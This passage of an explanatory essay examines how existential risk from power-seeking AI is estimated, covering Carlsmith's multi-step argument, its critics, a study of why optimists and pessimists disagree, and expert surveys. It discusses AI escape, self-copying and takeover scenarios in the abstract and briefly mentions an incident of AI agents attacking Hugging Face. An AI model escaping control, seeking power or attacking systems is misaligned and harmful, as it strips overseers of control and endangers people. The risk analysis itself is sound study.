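Finally, a catastrophe might happen without one of the steps. Carlsmith acknowledges all three problems and says that his 5% is, strictly speaking, a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He suggests adding a percentage point or two for cases that skip a step, such as systems that seek power without having all the abilities he describes.

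Other people's answers show signs of these effects. The superforecasters' overall estimate was about five times the product of their medians, though multiplying medians isn't the same as taking the median of each forecaster's product. Kokotajlo's estimates for the steps multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. These gaps might come from poor estimates of the steps, from paths that skip a step, or from overall estimates that were too high.

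The same mistakes can raise an estimate if someone lists routes to disaster instead of steps on one route. Suppose there are ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 1%, but a forecaster who is reluctant to go below 2% and assigns that to each route will get about 18%. Counting overlapping routes separately, such as "an AI escapes" and "an AI copies itself to outside computers", raises the total further.

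Nate Soares, who also reviewed Carlsmith's estimate, thought it more natural to ask what has to go right for humanity to survive. If survival requires six things and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, humanity's chance of surviving is only about 26%. Eli Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, similarly thinks the question should be how people could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not just how they might avoid it for now. A world that gets to 2070 without a catastrophe could still be in great danger in 2071.

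The survival stories give a different estimate because any one of them is enough for humanity to survive. As Kate Vredenburgh observes in her commentary on them, people discussing AI risk usually assume that humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not, while the survival stories start from the opposite assumption. Adding survival stories lowers the estimated risk, whereas adding conditions that must all be met for survival raises it. Assigning 50% to every item would give a risk of 1.6% from six steps to disaster, 6% from four survival stories, and 98% from six conditions for survival.

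A sound calculation would give the same answer in all of these forms, so comparing them is a useful check. In an appendix, Carlsmith reduced his argument to three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He also restated it in terms of avoiding catastrophe. But he was already used to his original numbers, so these checks are weak evidence that they were unbiased. Soares used a similar short version and got about 77% by multiplying his probabilities that the systems become possible (85%), that alignment is much harder (95%), and that catastrophe follows (95%).

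A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen, which seemed far too high. The arithmetic is right, but 95% confidence that an event won't happen can be modest or extreme, depending on the event. Carlsmith replied that people who refuse to split a claim into parts may overlook how many things must be true for it to hold.

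### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The step-by-step estimates show where a few people disagree. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies the same question on a larger scale, using the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026.

The study used language models to summarise what each guest had said about AI and break it down into conclusions and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third combined their answers. The study sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and added premises that the speaker seemed to assume without stating. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 76% of which relied on at least one unstated premise. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

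For existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They compared nearly every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one and judged 82% of the pairs contradictory. They looked for root disagreements, which wouldn't disappear if the speakers settled another disagreement first. For comparison, they calculated how often each type of disagreement would appear if people disagreed equally about all kinds of premise.

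| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Definitions make up the rest. So these speakers disagree mostly about how AI will develop and what it will cause, and much less about the present state of the technology or what would be good for humanity. The most common pessimistic story was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for people. Optimists often answered that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future, or that AI won't have harmful drives because people design it and it doesn't evolve.

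One of their examples compares Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated. Both consider human extinction unacceptable. Koçak and colleagues traced their dispute to three questions:

- whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether many good AI systems could make a serious failure recoverable
- whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a risk that allows no second chance

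These questions are close to steps 4 and 5 of Carlsmith's argument. None of them is about whether proof is possible.

The two conclusions that the researchers compared could also both be true. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, and LeCun concludes that gradual development and countermeasures can keep the risks manageable. Yampolskiy clearly disagrees with LeCun about the danger, but none of the eight premises that Koçak and colleagues list for him gives a reason to think that an uncontrolled system would want to kill people.

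Fridman's guests aren't a random sample of experts, and the study's human check covered only how the models extracted arguments, not how they classified disagreements. The thousands of pairs come from fewer than 200 conclusions, so a few talkative guests could strongly affect the results, although the researchers allowed for this in their error margins. Still, researchers who had earlier brought opposing experts together for months of discussion also concluded that the experts differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

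### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys give very different probabilities of catastrophe, partly because they ask about different events. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. When they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. They asked another group about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. This suggests that many answers were rough guesses that depended on the wording.

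In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause. The superforecasters' figure was about 1% and the specialists' about 6%, based on the blog post *The Extinction Tournament*, which says Ord's estimate of 16% was 16 times the first and 2.5 times the second. Both groups considered AI the most likely cause. Participants were encouraged to argue with each other, but one later wrote under Carlsmith's post that their group had hardly argued.

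Also in 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, if no other catastrophe came first. A takeover could leave people alive, so this figure isn't directly comparable with an estimate of extinction. But the different definitions probably account for only part of the difference.

Even the same people can give quite different figures for different questions. The superforecasters in the Good Judgment project gave 1% for catastrophe through Carlsmith's six steps by 2070. They gave 6% for catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. They thought there was a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, which implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. The later deadline could explain the difference, so the answers aren't necessarily inconsistent.

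The most recent of these figures comes from a survey that METR published in August 2025, in which superforecasters gave a median of 0.15% for doom by 2100. The survey asked for an intuitive impression, not a detailed forecast. It also came almost a year before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an incident that may have changed some answers.

An average of these numbers would have no clear meaning because they refer to different outcomes and dates. They do show that a probability above 99% is far from typical among researchers or forecasters. The forecasters could all be wrong, though, and majority disagreement with a number is only modest evidence against it.

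### Choices that nobody has made yet

Every number in these surveys includes a guess about what people will do. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, the physicist and writer Nielsen (2023) thinks this makes "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because humanity's choices could make doom almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. He was frustrated to hear people at AI companies talk about their probability of doom as if their own decisions didn't affect it.

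Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if companies race to build superintelligence and 1% if governments agree to slow them down, and that the two outcomes are equally likely. The overall risk is then 15.5%. That figure alone doesn't show that an agreement would cut the risk by 29 percentage points. If the agreement later became certain, the figure would fall to 1%, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI.

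Carlsmith's estimate similarly combines the two. His numbers for steps 4 and 5 depend on how cautious companies are and whether governments cooperate, as well as on how AI systems behave. A reader who thinks AI is just as dangerous but trusts governments more would get a lower result.

This is a good objection to using a single number, but it doesn't show that probabilities are unnecessary. Choosing between a race and an agreement still requires estimating the risk under each. A forecast of which one will happen is also useful, for instance to someone deciding whether to spend their career working on an agreement. Both estimates are easier to use if the forecaster states them separately.

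Nielsen believes the risk is serious, but he doesn't think there is a decisive argument either way. He warns that it's easy to confuse "I don't know of a solution" with "there is no solution". In the 1970s and 1980s, many people expected population growth to end in disaster, but urbanisation, birth control and better food production largely removed the threat. Such examples don't show whether anyone will find a way to control superintelligence, but they are a reason for a risk estimate to allow for solutions that nobody has thought of yet.
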